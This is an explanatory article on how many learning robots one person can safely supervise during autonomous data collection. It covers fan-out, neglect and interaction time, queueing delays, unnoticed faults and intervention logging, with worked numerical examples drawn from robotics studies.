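# How many learning robots one person can safely supervise

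## What a supervision ratio counts

A supervision ratio is the number of robots running at once for each person responsible for them at that moment. The ratio matters most in robot learning, where robots learn skills from recorded experience rather than step-by-step instructions. Training produces a policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Engineers also write some policies by hand, as scripts. Learned policies require a great many recordings of robots handling real objects, and someone has to arrange to collect them.

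The direct way to collect training data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot, often from a distance, and the policy learns to imitate the recording. This requires one person per robot. In autonomous data collection, the robots attempt tasks under their own policies, and one supervisor can watch several of them, help them and stop them if necessary. The supervision ratio is the number of robots a project assigned to each supervisor during autonomous collection. It differs from fan-out, which is researchers' term for an estimate of how many robots one person could keep working.

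### One arm, one cycle

*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes what must be close to the smallest possible case. The setup is one self-built arm with six motors, a cube, a tray and a taped square on the table. One learned policy carries the cube from the square to the tray and a second brings it back, so each task sets up the other.

A cycle begins when a camera locates the cube and a scheduling program selects the task that fits its position. The policy then drives the arm for up to 48 seconds. Image software checks where the cube came to rest, and a log records the outcome, the time taken and the distance the joints travelled. The arm then returns to a fixed home pose, which takes about five seconds, and the cycle repeats. One complete attempt is an episode. If the cube is out of bounds, the software calls for a person.

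In five sessions in October 2026, totaling 51 minutes of robot time, the arm made 79 valid attempts and succeeded in 58. People intervened 11 times. An intervention is any act by which a person stops, corrects or takes over a running robot; Telrandhe and Sharma also count putting the cube where the arm can reach it.

Larger projects run the same cycle with harder steps. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind's mobile robots collected data in offices, kitchens and cafeterias for seven months. A robot first drives to a spot with objects in view. One AI model describes the scene in words, a language model proposes tasks, and a second pass of the language model discards those that look unsafe or beyond the robot's abilities. The robot then attempts a task under a script, a learned policy or teleoperation, and the system scores the recording for novelty. The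 survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends storing the policy version, the commands after safety filtering, the reset method, the reason the episode ended and any human involvement along with the video. Without a record of human involvement, nobody can work out afterwards how much human time went into the data.

Resetting the scene between attempts is often the step that needs a person, though some tasks reset themselves. Another survey with the same short title, *Physical AI* (2026), cites the QT-Opt project, in which seven arms made over 580,000 attempts at grasping objects from bins in roughly 800 robot-hours and dropped the objects back in afterwards. Few useful tasks reset this easily. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) had a robot hang an oven mitt on a hook. The mitt jammed under the hook or fell out of reach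 about once in 100 attempts, until they tied a string to it. They judge that a reset that fails even 1% of the time still requires a lot of human monitoring.

### Why a policy in training is hard to predict

A conventional factory robot repeats motions that engineers have already tested. A policy in training has only its data to go on, and it can easily end up in situations the data doesn't cover. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how small errors compound until the robot reaches states that no demonstrator visited, where the policy has nothing to imitate. Telrandhe and Sharma's placing policy succeeded the first time it ran on its own, then failed five times out of five inside the loop. Every demonstration had started from the home pose, but each new episode started wherever the last one had ended. A five-second return to the home pose fixed the problem, but a supervisor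 who had seen only the first success would have had no reason to expect the failures.

New surroundings have a similar effect. The learned policy in *AutoRT* succeeded in 4.7% of its 936 episodes, compared with 82% for teleoperation, because the rooms and tasks differed so much from those in its training data.

Some of the odd movement is deliberate. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, the robot has to try actions that may prove useless. Under the operating procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), operators are to leave the arm alone when it wanders in a direction unrelated to the task, as long as it stays within safety boundaries, until the episode times out. Supervisors then have a harder judgement to make, because a strange motion is poor evidence of a fault.

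The policy may also change during the shift. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots sent data to one training system, which sent updated policies back while they worked. Two robots could be running different versions at the same time, and what a supervisor learned about a robot in the morning might not hold in the afternoon. Even a fixed policy can become less reliable. Mirchandani and colleagues saw the success rate on the oven mitt fall over several hundred attempts in a day, and they suspect that the mitt was slowly losing its shape.

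Robots usually need less help as training proceeds. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a single operator stepped in whenever failure was close but the situation was still recoverable. The share of human-controlled steps fell from roughly 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. A ratio of robots to supervisors that works late in training may therefore be far too high at the start.

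### The supervisor's jobs

Preventing harm is the most urgent job. The person may have seconds or less to act, depending on the robot and the hazard, so they have to be looking in the right direction already. Ahn and colleagues required at least one person to keep all the robots within line of sight unless a barrier closed off the workspace. Their robots also paused when the force on a joint passed a threshold, and each had a physical emergency stop. A person can also prevent harm by refusing a task before the robot moves. In a sample of 259 tasks that the software proposed, 31 should not have gone ahead. The software's filter rejected 17 of them, and human teleoperators rejected the other 14.

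A stuck robot can usually wait longer, but it collects fewer useful recordings the longer it stands idle or repeats a hopeless movement. At the end of its first session, Telrandhe and Sharma's arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it, and the scheduler would have kept ordering the same attempt indefinitely. Software can handle some of these recoveries. The system in *Recova* (2026) checks every ten seconds whether the robot needs help, allows up to 50 seconds for an automatic recovery, and passes control to the operator if that fails. People appear to notice stalls readily. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants supervising a simulated robot tended to intervene when its progress stalled. This habit is good for the data but protects less against harm, because an arm about to hit something has not stalled.

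Giving demonstrations by teleoperation takes a person's full attention. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes it a separate job. Its Teleoperator stays in one place with a virtual-reality interface and controls one robot at a time, while a Floor Operator watches the fleet, calls for takeovers and resets scenes. Learning to teleoperate well can take weeks or months. A teleoperator can start a planned demonstration whenever they are free, but has to begin a rescue while the attempt is still worth saving. Teleoperation also conflicts with other duties. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that they kept teleoperation output high, though this may have meant helping the autonomous robots less often.

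Resetting takes physical work and often a walk across the floor, but little thought. It can wait a long time if the robot stays still, and the software in *HELP* locks the robot while the Floor Operator works at its station. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop to test policies rather than train them. People had to step in three times in 24 hours, for about three minutes in total. Zhou and colleagues assume that help may take 30 minutes to arrive by day and eight hours at night, which would be far too long for an emergency stop.

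Labelling, in its simplest form, means marking an episode as a success or a failure. Each label takes a moment and can be added at any time while the recording exists, but training cannot use the episode until then. The number of episodes makes labelling difficult. In the 96-robot run of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the fleet completed 24 episodes a minute and operators labelled them, which works out to one label every two and a half seconds across the team. Automatic labelling helps only where it is accurate. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a properly folded sock, and it was wrong 10–20% of the time.

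Repairs occupy a person for the longest. The same 96-robot run had a fault every 22 minutes on average. Software restarted crashed control programs automatically, but operators had to repair the hardware, and hardware faults lasted a median of 8 minutes and as long as 72. A broken robot can wait for repair if it has stopped safely, but the operator isn't watching the other robots while fixing it.

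### Four counts for one fleet

People use the word "ratio" for at least four different counts, which can differ widely. In an invented example, a company owns 20 robots and has 6 employees. This afternoon, 12 of the robots are running and 3 people are on the floor. Two of those people hold a stop control, a button or similar device that halts robots immediately.

| Count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
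| Robots owned per employee | 20 ÷ 6 | about 3.3 |
| Robots running per person on shift | 12 ÷ 3 | 4 |
| Robots running per person holding a stop control | 12 ÷ 2 | 6 |
| Human minutes per robot-hour, floor staff only | (3 × 60) ÷ 12 | 15 |

Robots owned per employee is a budgeting figure. It includes robots in storage and payroll staff, and hiring two accountants would lower it to 2.5 without changing anything on the floor. A site can own far more robots than it runs at once. *AutoRT* used 53 robots over seven months but ran just over 20 at once at its peak. The site in *Learning from Fleet Experience* supports 100 robots, 96 took part in the largest run, and an average of 65 were executing a task at any one time outside the lunch break.

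The supervision ratio usually means the number of robots running per person on shift. It describes the workload on the floor fairly well if everyone there has the same duties, but in many projects they do not.

Human minutes per robot-hour runs in the opposite direction, so a lower number means fewer people. If it counts all the time people are present, it adds nothing to the robots-per-person ratio, because 60 minutes divided by 4 robots per person is always 15. With all six employees included, it would be 30. The measure is more informative when it counts only the time people spend handling robots. If each of the three people on the invented floor does this for 12 minutes in the hour, the figure drops from 15 to 3, although the same three people are present.

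In Telrandhe and Sharma's logs, hands-on human time comes to roughly 3 minutes per robot-hour under one scheduling rule and 11 under another. A single 130-second repair makes up more than half of the human time behind the higher figure, so the comparison rests on very little evidence. Hoque and colleagues propose a related measure, the return on human effort, which divides the whole fleet's reward by the human time spent helping it, with a correction for the numbers of robots and people.

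Such measures suit a project that wants the most data from its staff, but they don't count the time people spend watching the robots. The three minutes of help in *AutoEval* come to less than eight seconds per robot-hour, and the assumed delays allow for long stretches with nobody nearby. Such stretches may be reasonable for a small arm that software confines to a fixed workspace, but these figures would be a poor argument for leaving a heavy mobile robot alone among people.

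The number of running robots per person holding a stop control bears most directly on safety. To prevent harm, a person has to see the hazard, decide to act and have the means to halt the machine. A colleague without a control can only shout to someone who has one, which takes time. In the invented fleet, this count is 6, compared with 4 for the ordinary ratio.

Even 6 robots per person is a best case, because it assumes that both holders are watching. If one of them puts on a headset to give a ten-minute demonstration, the other has to watch all 12 robots. If each control halts only its own half of the fleet, nobody is ready to stop the other 6. *HELP* also has 6 robots per person by headcount, with two people and 12 robots, but the Floor Operator does most of the watching while also resetting scenes. An average over the shift can hide such moments, so a project should also report the worst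 of them. Lunch is the most predictable, and the 96-robot run handled it by pausing the robots for an hour while the operators were away.

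## Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person could keep working. It depends on how long a robot can work alone and how long a person then needs to correct it. Olsen and Goodrich introduced the idea in their 2003 paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, where they set out to measure how much human attention a robot saves.

### How performance falls without attention

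Olsen and Goodrich start with an imaginary robot that drives in whatever direction its user chooses and stops at the first tree or rock. Its performance is the speed at which it approaches a target. On any one leg, it performs fully until it stops, and then its performance drops to zero. Because obstacles lie at different distances, the robot stops sooner on some legs than on others, so performance averaged over many legs declines gradually. The neglect curve plots this average against the time since the user last attended to the robot, and neglect tolerance is how well performance holds up as that time increases. Denser obstacles make the curve fall sooner.

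To get a single number from the curve, someone has to choose a minimum acceptable level of performance. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below that level. The same robot will have a shorter neglect time if the minimum is 90% of full performance than if it is 50%.

Interaction time is how long a person must then attend to the robot to restore its performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define it in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* as the expected time needed to bring the robot to peak performance, and they use "neglect tolerance" for neglect time and interaction time together. Interaction time starts when the person turns to the robot, which may be well before they touch the controls. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation,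 planning what it should do and giving the command. Thinking usually takes longer than working the controls. Help doesn't always restore performance. For example, people's corrections in the *Q-OIL* study were often worse than the fully trained policy's actions.

### Where the "plus one" comes from

Suppose each robot arm works acceptably for 8 minutes alone and then needs 2 minutes of attention. After helping arm A, the supervisor has 8 minutes before A needs attention again. That is enough time for a 2-minute visit to each of arms B, C, D and E. The supervisor returns to A just as its 8 minutes run out.

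Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5

The division gives the number of other arms, and the "plus one" is A itself. Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result from the share of a person's time that one robot takes, which they call robot attention demand. Each arm needs 2 minutes in every 10, or 20%, so five arms use all of the supervisor's time. A sixth would stretch the round to 12 minutes and leave each arm alone for 10 of them, two minutes too long.

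A year later, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divided activity time by interaction time instead. Activity time is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command. It includes the neglect time, plus whatever part of the interaction time the robot spends working. If O is that part, as a fraction between 0 and 1, then:

Activity time = O × interaction time + neglect time

Fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + O

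The two formulas therefore agree only when O is 1, meaning that the robot keeps working throughout the help it receives, as a car keeps moving while its driver steers. The invented arm would then have an activity time of 10 minutes and a fan-out of 10 ÷ 2, or 5. If the arm stands still during the help, as a factory robot does during setup, O is 0 and the fan-out is 8 ÷ 2, or 4.

The supervisor looks after five arms in both cases. When arms stop for help, each works 8 minutes in every 10, so on average four of the five are working. Olsen and Wood's formula gives the number of robots working at an average moment, whereas the original formula gives the number in one person's care. In data collection, an arm keeps moving when a teleoperator rescues it and usually stops when someone resets the scene. Five is the relevant figure for a supervision ratio because the supervisor is still responsible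 for the paused arm.

### Fan-out in experiments

Neglect time and interaction time are both hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first put simulated robots at random places in a maze, gave them random goals and timed them until they stopped making progress. The resulting neglect times were too long. In videotapes, users redirected robots before the robots got into trouble, and often set only short goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which ends when the robot stops making progress or the user gives it a new command.

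To measure fan-out, they gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and averaged the number that were active. They had no way to time a person's thinking, so they calculated "interaction effort" by dividing activity time by the measured fan-out. This made the test of the formula indirect. If the formula holds, robots of different ability should produce about the same interaction effort when the controls are the same.

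Eight people at a time raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes. The races had cash prizes because some earlier volunteers had taken their pay without trying hard. The simplest type of robot stopped at every obstacle, another bounced off them, and the most capable planned a path around those it could sense.

| Robot type | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Effort, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Effort, 22% obstacles |
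|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Within each maze type, the differences in effort were not statistically significant, which supports the formula. The formula held less well on a smaller screen that forced people to scroll, where the simple robot took clearly more effort than the other two. The table also shows that fan-out depends on the environment, so quoting one figure per robot can mislead. With fewer obstacles, the planning robot's fan-out rose from about 5 to about 9, although neither the robot nor its controls had changed.

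Crandall and colleagues measured the neglect curve more directly, by forcing people to look away. Forty students guided a simulated robot through mazes, and software switched them to arithmetic or a second robot for set periods of 5 to 60 seconds. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of capacity, while robots that were steered by joystick or needed an instruction at each junction had dropped to about zero. When eight people drove a real robot around a condemned building, the waypoint method still withstood neglect better, but it lost some of its overall advantage because of errors in the robot's estimate of its position. A neglect time measured in simulation may therefore not apply to the real robot.

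They then used curves from 13 people to predict how quickly 24 others would complete a search with three simulated robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished much sooner than predicted.

Those predictions concerned completion times. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested predictions of fan-out. Twelve people had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze with two, four, six or eight simulated robots, and lost any robot still inside at the end. They performed best with between four and six robots. The neglect-time formula predicted a fan-out in that range only with measurements from six- or eight-robot teams. With measurements from smaller teams, its estimates were too low. Adding wait time to interaction time made the estimates vary less,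 but they were still too low. None of the four methods tested was consistently right.

The main reason was that neglect time changed with the size of the team. People supervising two robots cut neglect periods short by correcting every odd movement, while people supervising eight let those periods run. The robots in larger teams also had farther to go. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the supervisor is. Measuring it with no supervisor present can overestimate it, as happened for Olsen and Wood, and measuring it with a supervisor who has little else to do can underestimate it.

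Some published fan-outs come from calculation alone. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a robot on a simulated search-and-rescue task. The share of time they spent on the robot implied a fan-out of 2.30 if it could plan and 1.66 if it could not. These figures help compare two designs, but they are weak evidence that a person can run two robots.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula treats the robots as independent, which Crandall and colleagues define to mean that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. Their three-robot teams weren't independent, because any robot could collect any target. In the complex mazes, people beat the predictions because they parked robots in different areas and waited for a target to appear near one of them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction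 time for each. But dependence can also make supervision harder, as when two arms carry a box together and the supervisor can't leave either one alone. Robots that run the same learned policy also share its faults, so a bad update could shorten all their neglect times at once.

One pair of times can also describe a whole team only if the robots are alike. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to attend to all the others. Suppose that one of the five invented arms has a new task and can work alone for only 3 minutes. The average neglect time is then 7 minutes, which suggests a fan-out of 4.5, or four whole robots. But attending to three other arms takes 6 minutes, which is longer than the arm with the new task can wait. Even if the supervisor returns to that arm after each visit to another one, only two others fit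 into the schedule, so the team falls from five arms to three.

Another assumption is that robots need help at regular intervals. Eight minutes is an average, and two arms may stop at the same moment. One must then wait, and someone supervising five arms has no spare time to catch up. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggests that operators may be more effective when working below maximum capacity.

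The difference between average and actual demand on an operator matters most when the average is low. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded how long a single arm ran on each of four tasks and how long an operator spent restoring the scene after failed resets. They calculated that ten such arms would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. By the same arithmetic, an operator who was busy 100% of the time could supervise between 32 and 117 arms. However, they presented the ten-arm figures as estimates and did not run ten arms. The operator's help totalled only 21 to 45 seconds per task, so one awkward jam could have changed the result substantially.

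Measurements on one robot can miss the effect of switching between several. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining the context of each robot was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. If this added 30 seconds to each visit in the invented case, fan-out would drop to 4.2 and one person could no longer supervise five arms. The evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. When Olsen and Wood slowed their bouncing robots, so that people kept 4.4 active rather than 1.6, the effort per robot was 40% higher. Crandall and Cummings found that visits were about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, but people less often chose the robot that most needed attention. Part of the effect may therefore be poorer choices, which interaction time does not measure.

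### Why fan-out is not a safety limit

The assumption about the level of performance matters most for safety. These experiments defined performance as progress towards a goal, but a robot can make excellent progress while endangering someone. An arm sorting parts at full speed while a colleague leans into its workspace would show no drop in performance until it hit them, so its neglect curve would give the supervisor no reason to check it sooner.

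Olsen and Wood's simulated robots could not crash, so their fan-outs do not measure harm. Crandall and Cummings used a score that added one point for each object collected and subtracted one for each robot lost. Teams of six and eight robots collected about three more objects than teams of two, but they also lost more robots than teams of two or four. As Crandall and Cummings note, the best team size depends on the relative value of objects and robots, so a heavier penalty would have favoured smaller teams. This scoring method cannot be extended to an injured colleague, because there is no accepted way to weigh an injury against objects collected.

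Fan-out is also an imperfect guide to output. Slower robots take longer to reach an obstacle, so they can be neglected for longer. In Olsen and Wood's test, slowing the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed raised fan-out from 1.62 to 4.44. By a rough measure, the number of active robots multiplied by their speed, the slow robots covered only a little over half as much ground. Slower motion may well be safer, but slowing the robots would raise fan-out even if it were not.

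A team at its full fan-out also leaves the supervisor no free time. This is good for data collection, and *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats a busier operator as a sign that its system gathers useful corrections more efficiently. But it is a serious weakness for safety because, in the invented case, four arms are always running while the supervisor attends to the fifth.

The required level can account for harm. Crandall and colleagues suggest that a designer could set the threshold at being "90% confident that the robot won't fail". Suppose that a robot arm fails at random, on average once an hour. The chance that it runs for t minutes without failing is e^(−t/60), which falls to 90% after 6.3 minutes, so that is its neglect time. With 2 minutes of attention per visit, fan-out is 4.2, so one person could supervise four arms. If the threshold is 99% confidence instead, neglect time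 falls to 36 seconds and fan-out to 1.3, so one person could supervise only one arm.

The stricter figure reflects the risk more accurately, but it still only describes how often the supervisor should visit. Whether the supervisor can prevent a particular accident depends instead on the intervention window, the time in which a stop would still prevent the harm.

### When the robot is learning

All these experiments used robots whose abilities stayed the same. A learning robot's neglect curve changes after every policy update, usually for the better. In ARMADA, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of trials with two updates between them. If training lengthened the hypothetical arm's neglect time from 8 minutes to 18, its fan-out would double to 10.

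When a policy improves, the supervisor's workload doesn't always fall by as much. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), software chose between a learned policy and other forms of control. As the learned policy improved, its share of control over one task rose from 36% to 91%. It probably took over much of that share from other software, since people intervened only 0.77% of the time across the project's tasks. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training on the 96 robots cut failures in a phone-packaging task from 20.8% to 1.7%. But operators had to provide labels and resets for successful episodes too, and a robot that needs a person at the end of each episode has a neglect time of one episode, however rarely it fails.

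Updates can also make a policy worse. In one of Qiao and colleagues' simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 75% to 95% and then fell to 85% in successive rounds. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so the drop may be due to chance. A supervisor would have fewer trials to go on, and so would also be unsure whether an update had made the policy worse.

A new task can cause much larger changes, even if it looks almost identical to the old one. Qiao and colleagues had a real robot arm place a disk over a rod, and wrapped tape around the rod to tighten the fit. The trained policy succeeded in 60% of trials with six layers of tape and 30% with seven. With eight it always failed, and the robot triggered its own safety stop. Going from six layers to eight added only about 0.7 mm to the rod's diameter. If the robot's failures need human help, a robot-to-supervisor ratio based on the looser fit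 would give the supervisor more robots than they could handle.

Neglect time also depends on which situations the robot practises. *Mulligan* (2026) uses the policy's performance to guide that choice, which appears to direct human help towards difficult situations. The share of human control still generally declined, but a robot trained this way could have a longer neglect time in ordinary work than in training.

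Neglect time also varies with operators' habits. Under the operating procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, operators leave a wandering arm alone but step in early if severe deviations recur. The same policy would show a longer neglect time under the first instruction than under the second. The project also found that operators could not follow the procedure strictly, so two supervisors on the same shift might record different neglect times for the same robot.

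### Measuring again after a change

A measured ratio applies only to the policy, task, workspace and staff it was measured with. Measuring it again requires a log of when each robot began to need help, when the help ended, why the person stepped in and which policy version was running. *Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, uses a measure close to neglect time, which is one hour of continuous operation divided by the number of interventions. On the same real-world logistics task, the company's policy averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions and a rival policy averaged 46.1 seconds.

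If each intervention took 20 seconds (an invented figure) and these averages stood in for neglect time, fan-out would be about 7.9 for the company's policy and 3.3 for the other. Switching from the company's policy to the other would more than halve the number of robots a person could keep productive. The measure is less useful for safety because it counts a robot running out of time and an operator's emergency stop as the same kind of event. If the log records the reason for each intervention, a project can calculate separate times for stalls and hazards.

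After an update or a change of task, a project could go back to one or two robots per person, measure neglect time and interaction time, and add robots in steps. It should measure both again at each step, given how much neglect time changed with team size in Crandall and Cummings's study. It would also be wise to plan around the shorter neglect times in the log rather than the average, because the shorter times cause robots to need help at the same time.

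Good policies take a long time to measure. If interventions come at random, the relative uncertainty in their average spacing is roughly one divided by the square root of their number. The *Habilis-β* policy needed about 26 interventions in its hour, which gives an uncertainty of around 20%. A policy that needs help every half hour would need only about two interventions in the same time, and the estimate would be almost useless. An hour with no interventions shows, with 95% confidence, only that the average spacing is at least 20 minutes.

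Dangerous events should be much rarer than stalls, so the problem is worse for them. A project would need about 3,000 robot-hours without a dangerous event to show, with the same confidence, that a policy causes no more than one per 1,000 hours. A fleet of 96 robots working eight hours a day would take nearly four days to accumulate those hours, and the policy would have to stay unchanged throughout.

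## Waiting for attention and losing track

The basic fan-out formula assumes that a supervisor notices a robot's trouble at once and is free to deal with it. With several robots, one may stand idle because the supervisor is busy with another or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Ignoring these delays makes the estimate of capacity too high, unless the measured neglect times are too short, as Crandall and Cummings's were with small teams.

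### Three kinds of wait time

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) revised the formula for people who supervise several uncrewed aircraft. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so problems that arrive together form a queue. The revised formula separates three kinds of time a robot spends waiting.

Interaction wait time (WTI) is the time a robot waits while the supervisor is already attending to it. For example, an arm with a jammed gripper waits while the supervisor looks at it and decides whether to reopen the gripper or clear the bin by hand. These waits are short in teleoperation, where the supervisor corrects the robot continuously, and long when the supervisor has to think of a new plan.

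Queue wait time (WTQ) is the time a robot waits while the supervisor helps another robot. The third kind (WTSA) is the time a robot waits because the supervisor doesn't know it needs help. "SA" stands for situation awareness, the research term for perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

Cummings and Mitchell add up the second and third kinds and put the total into the fan-out formula:

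WT = Σ WTQᵢ + Σ WTSAⱼ (with i from 1 to X, and j from 1 to Y)

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. X is the number of queues that build up, and Y is the number of periods in which the operator has lost track. IT(WTI) means that interaction time already includes the interaction wait, so the only new term is WT. A robot that waits a long time for each visit affects the result in the same way as a robot that takes a long time to help.

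### Five arms in a queue

The hypothetical arms from the fan-out example show how much a queue can matter even if the supervisor notices everything. One person supervises five arms, each of which works for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. If the arms need help at perfectly even intervals, four run while the fifth gets help, and none waits.

Now suppose that 8 and 2 minutes are only averages. An arm is equally likely to stop in any minute, whether it has just started or has been running for an hour. Help times vary in the same way, and the supervisor helps the arms in the order they stopped.

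Five running arms stop at a combined rate of 5/8 per minute, and a busy supervisor finishes visits at a rate of 1/2 per minute. Over a long shift, the number of stopped arms rises from zero to one as often as it falls from one to zero. The time with one arm stopped is therefore (5/8) ÷ (1/2), or 1.25, times the time with none stopped. Once one arm has stopped, only four others can, so the ratio of time with two stopped to time with one stopped is (4/8) ÷ (1/2), or 1. The remaining ratios are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Starting from 1 for no stopped arms and multiplying by each ratio in turn gives the "relative time" column below. Dividing each entry by the column's total of 5.02 gives the share of the shift.

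| Arms stopped | Relative time | Share of shift | Running | With supervisor | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 19.9% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 24.9% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 24.9% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 18.7% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 9.3% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 2.3% | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Weighting each row by its share of the shift gives averages of 3.2 arms running, 0.8 with the supervisor and 1.0 waiting. The supervisor is busy 80% of the time and visits average 2 minutes, so the supervisor completes 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4 visits per minute. The average wait is therefore 1.0 ÷ 0.4, or about 2.5 minutes, which is longer than the average visit.

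The supervisor is idle for a fifth of the shift, yet at least one arm is waiting during 55% of it. The idle time comes when no arm needs help, and the supervisor can't save it for later. Some waits are also much longer than average, and about 18% of the arms that stop wait more than five minutes.

With a wait of 2.5 minutes, the revised formula gives a limit of 8 ÷ (2 + 2.5) + 1, or 2.8 arms. But a smaller team would have shorter queues. The same calculation gives an average wait of 1.6 minutes for a team of four, which puts the limit at 3.2 arms, and 0.9 minutes for a team of three, which puts it at 3.7. Three is the largest team that stays within its own limit, so the revised formula supports three arms, while the original supported five.

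Three is a cautious answer because the formula counts the time an arm spends waiting as time the supervisor is busy, even though a waiting arm needs none of the supervisor's time. Cummings and Mitchell present the revised figure as an upper limit, not a prediction. They also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, four arms are just acceptable, since they would keep the supervisor busy 69% of the time, but five are too many.

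The queue is also sensitive to changes in the policy. If a bad update halved the average run to 4 minutes, only 1.9 of the five arms would be running on average, and the average wait would rise to 4.4 minutes.

### Trouble that nobody has noticed

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, queuing caused the smallest of the three delays. Twelve people, most of them with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy ground targets. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four displays, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

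Waits for the operator to notice a problem averaged 263.7 seconds, compared with 81.5 seconds for interaction waits and 35.0 seconds for queue waits. Typically, an aircraft circled because its operator had forgotten to order it to fire, or flew into a dangerous area while the operator did nothing. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the delays lowered the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

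With three people per display, the exact percentages don't mean much. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a wait as unnoticed whenever an aircraft needed attention and the operator wasn't working on anything. This would include operators who had seen the problem and were silently thinking it over, so the true figure for unnoticed waiting may be lower. But the gap between 264 seconds and 35 is wide enough that failing to notice was probably the bigger problem.

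One of the displays was meant to help with this by highlighting periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggesting changes to the schedule. People who used it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. In the harder session, their queue waits and unnoticed waits were both longer than those of people using the most automated display. A robot supervisor who labels recordings between visits could easily become absorbed in the same way.

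People can lose track when they have too little to do as well as too much. *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams* (Lewis and Sycara, 2011) describes two ways this happens. One is complacency, where a person trusts the automation more than it deserves and checks it too seldom. The other is automation bias, where the person sees evidence of a fault but trusts the machine anyway. Learning robots seem likely to cause both. Supervisors have little reason to keep checking a policy that has run smoothly all week, and they can easily dismiss a strange movement as part of the exploration the robot is supposed to do.

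Faults are harder to notice when a person watches more robots, even if the response is simple. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) had 39 people watch recorded video from either four or nine mobile robots and report any robot that stopped, circled on the spot or turned from side to side without advancing. Most people with four feeds reported more than 70% of the faults, while those with nine reported a smaller share and took longer to respond. Because they only had to select the robot and press a button, most of the delay must have come from noticing the fault.

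The robots in those videos were faulty about 30% of the time, far more often than robots in a well-run fleet, and each test lasted only two minutes. The experiment therefore tested people under constant pressure and can't show how well they would watch nine reliable robots for four hours.

In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), novices supervised either three or six simulated robots. In both cases one robot strayed from its route every five seconds, so the larger team gave people more places to look but no more problems to solve. When the display also listed warnings, people tended to fixate on them. This helps if the warnings are complete, but it draws attention away from any robot whose fault the software has missed.

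### The cost of switching

Each time a supervisor returns to a robot, they have to work out its situation again. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation and count it as part of the interaction wait. They could not measure it because their software recorded when a person selected an aircraft, but nothing on the screen showed when the person understood its situation.

Dahiya and colleagues interrupted people who were monitoring robots through video feeds. In some tests, people had to leave the feeds to answer questions about a possibly faulty robot. In others, they had to retype a message to a colleague. Neither task significantly changed the share of faults that people reported or the time they took to respond. However, if a robot failed during an interruption, response time was measured only from when the person returned to the feeds. The result therefore shows that people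 resumed monitoring about as well as before, but not that the robots were safe to leave, because a robot could have been faulty for the whole interruption without affecting the score.

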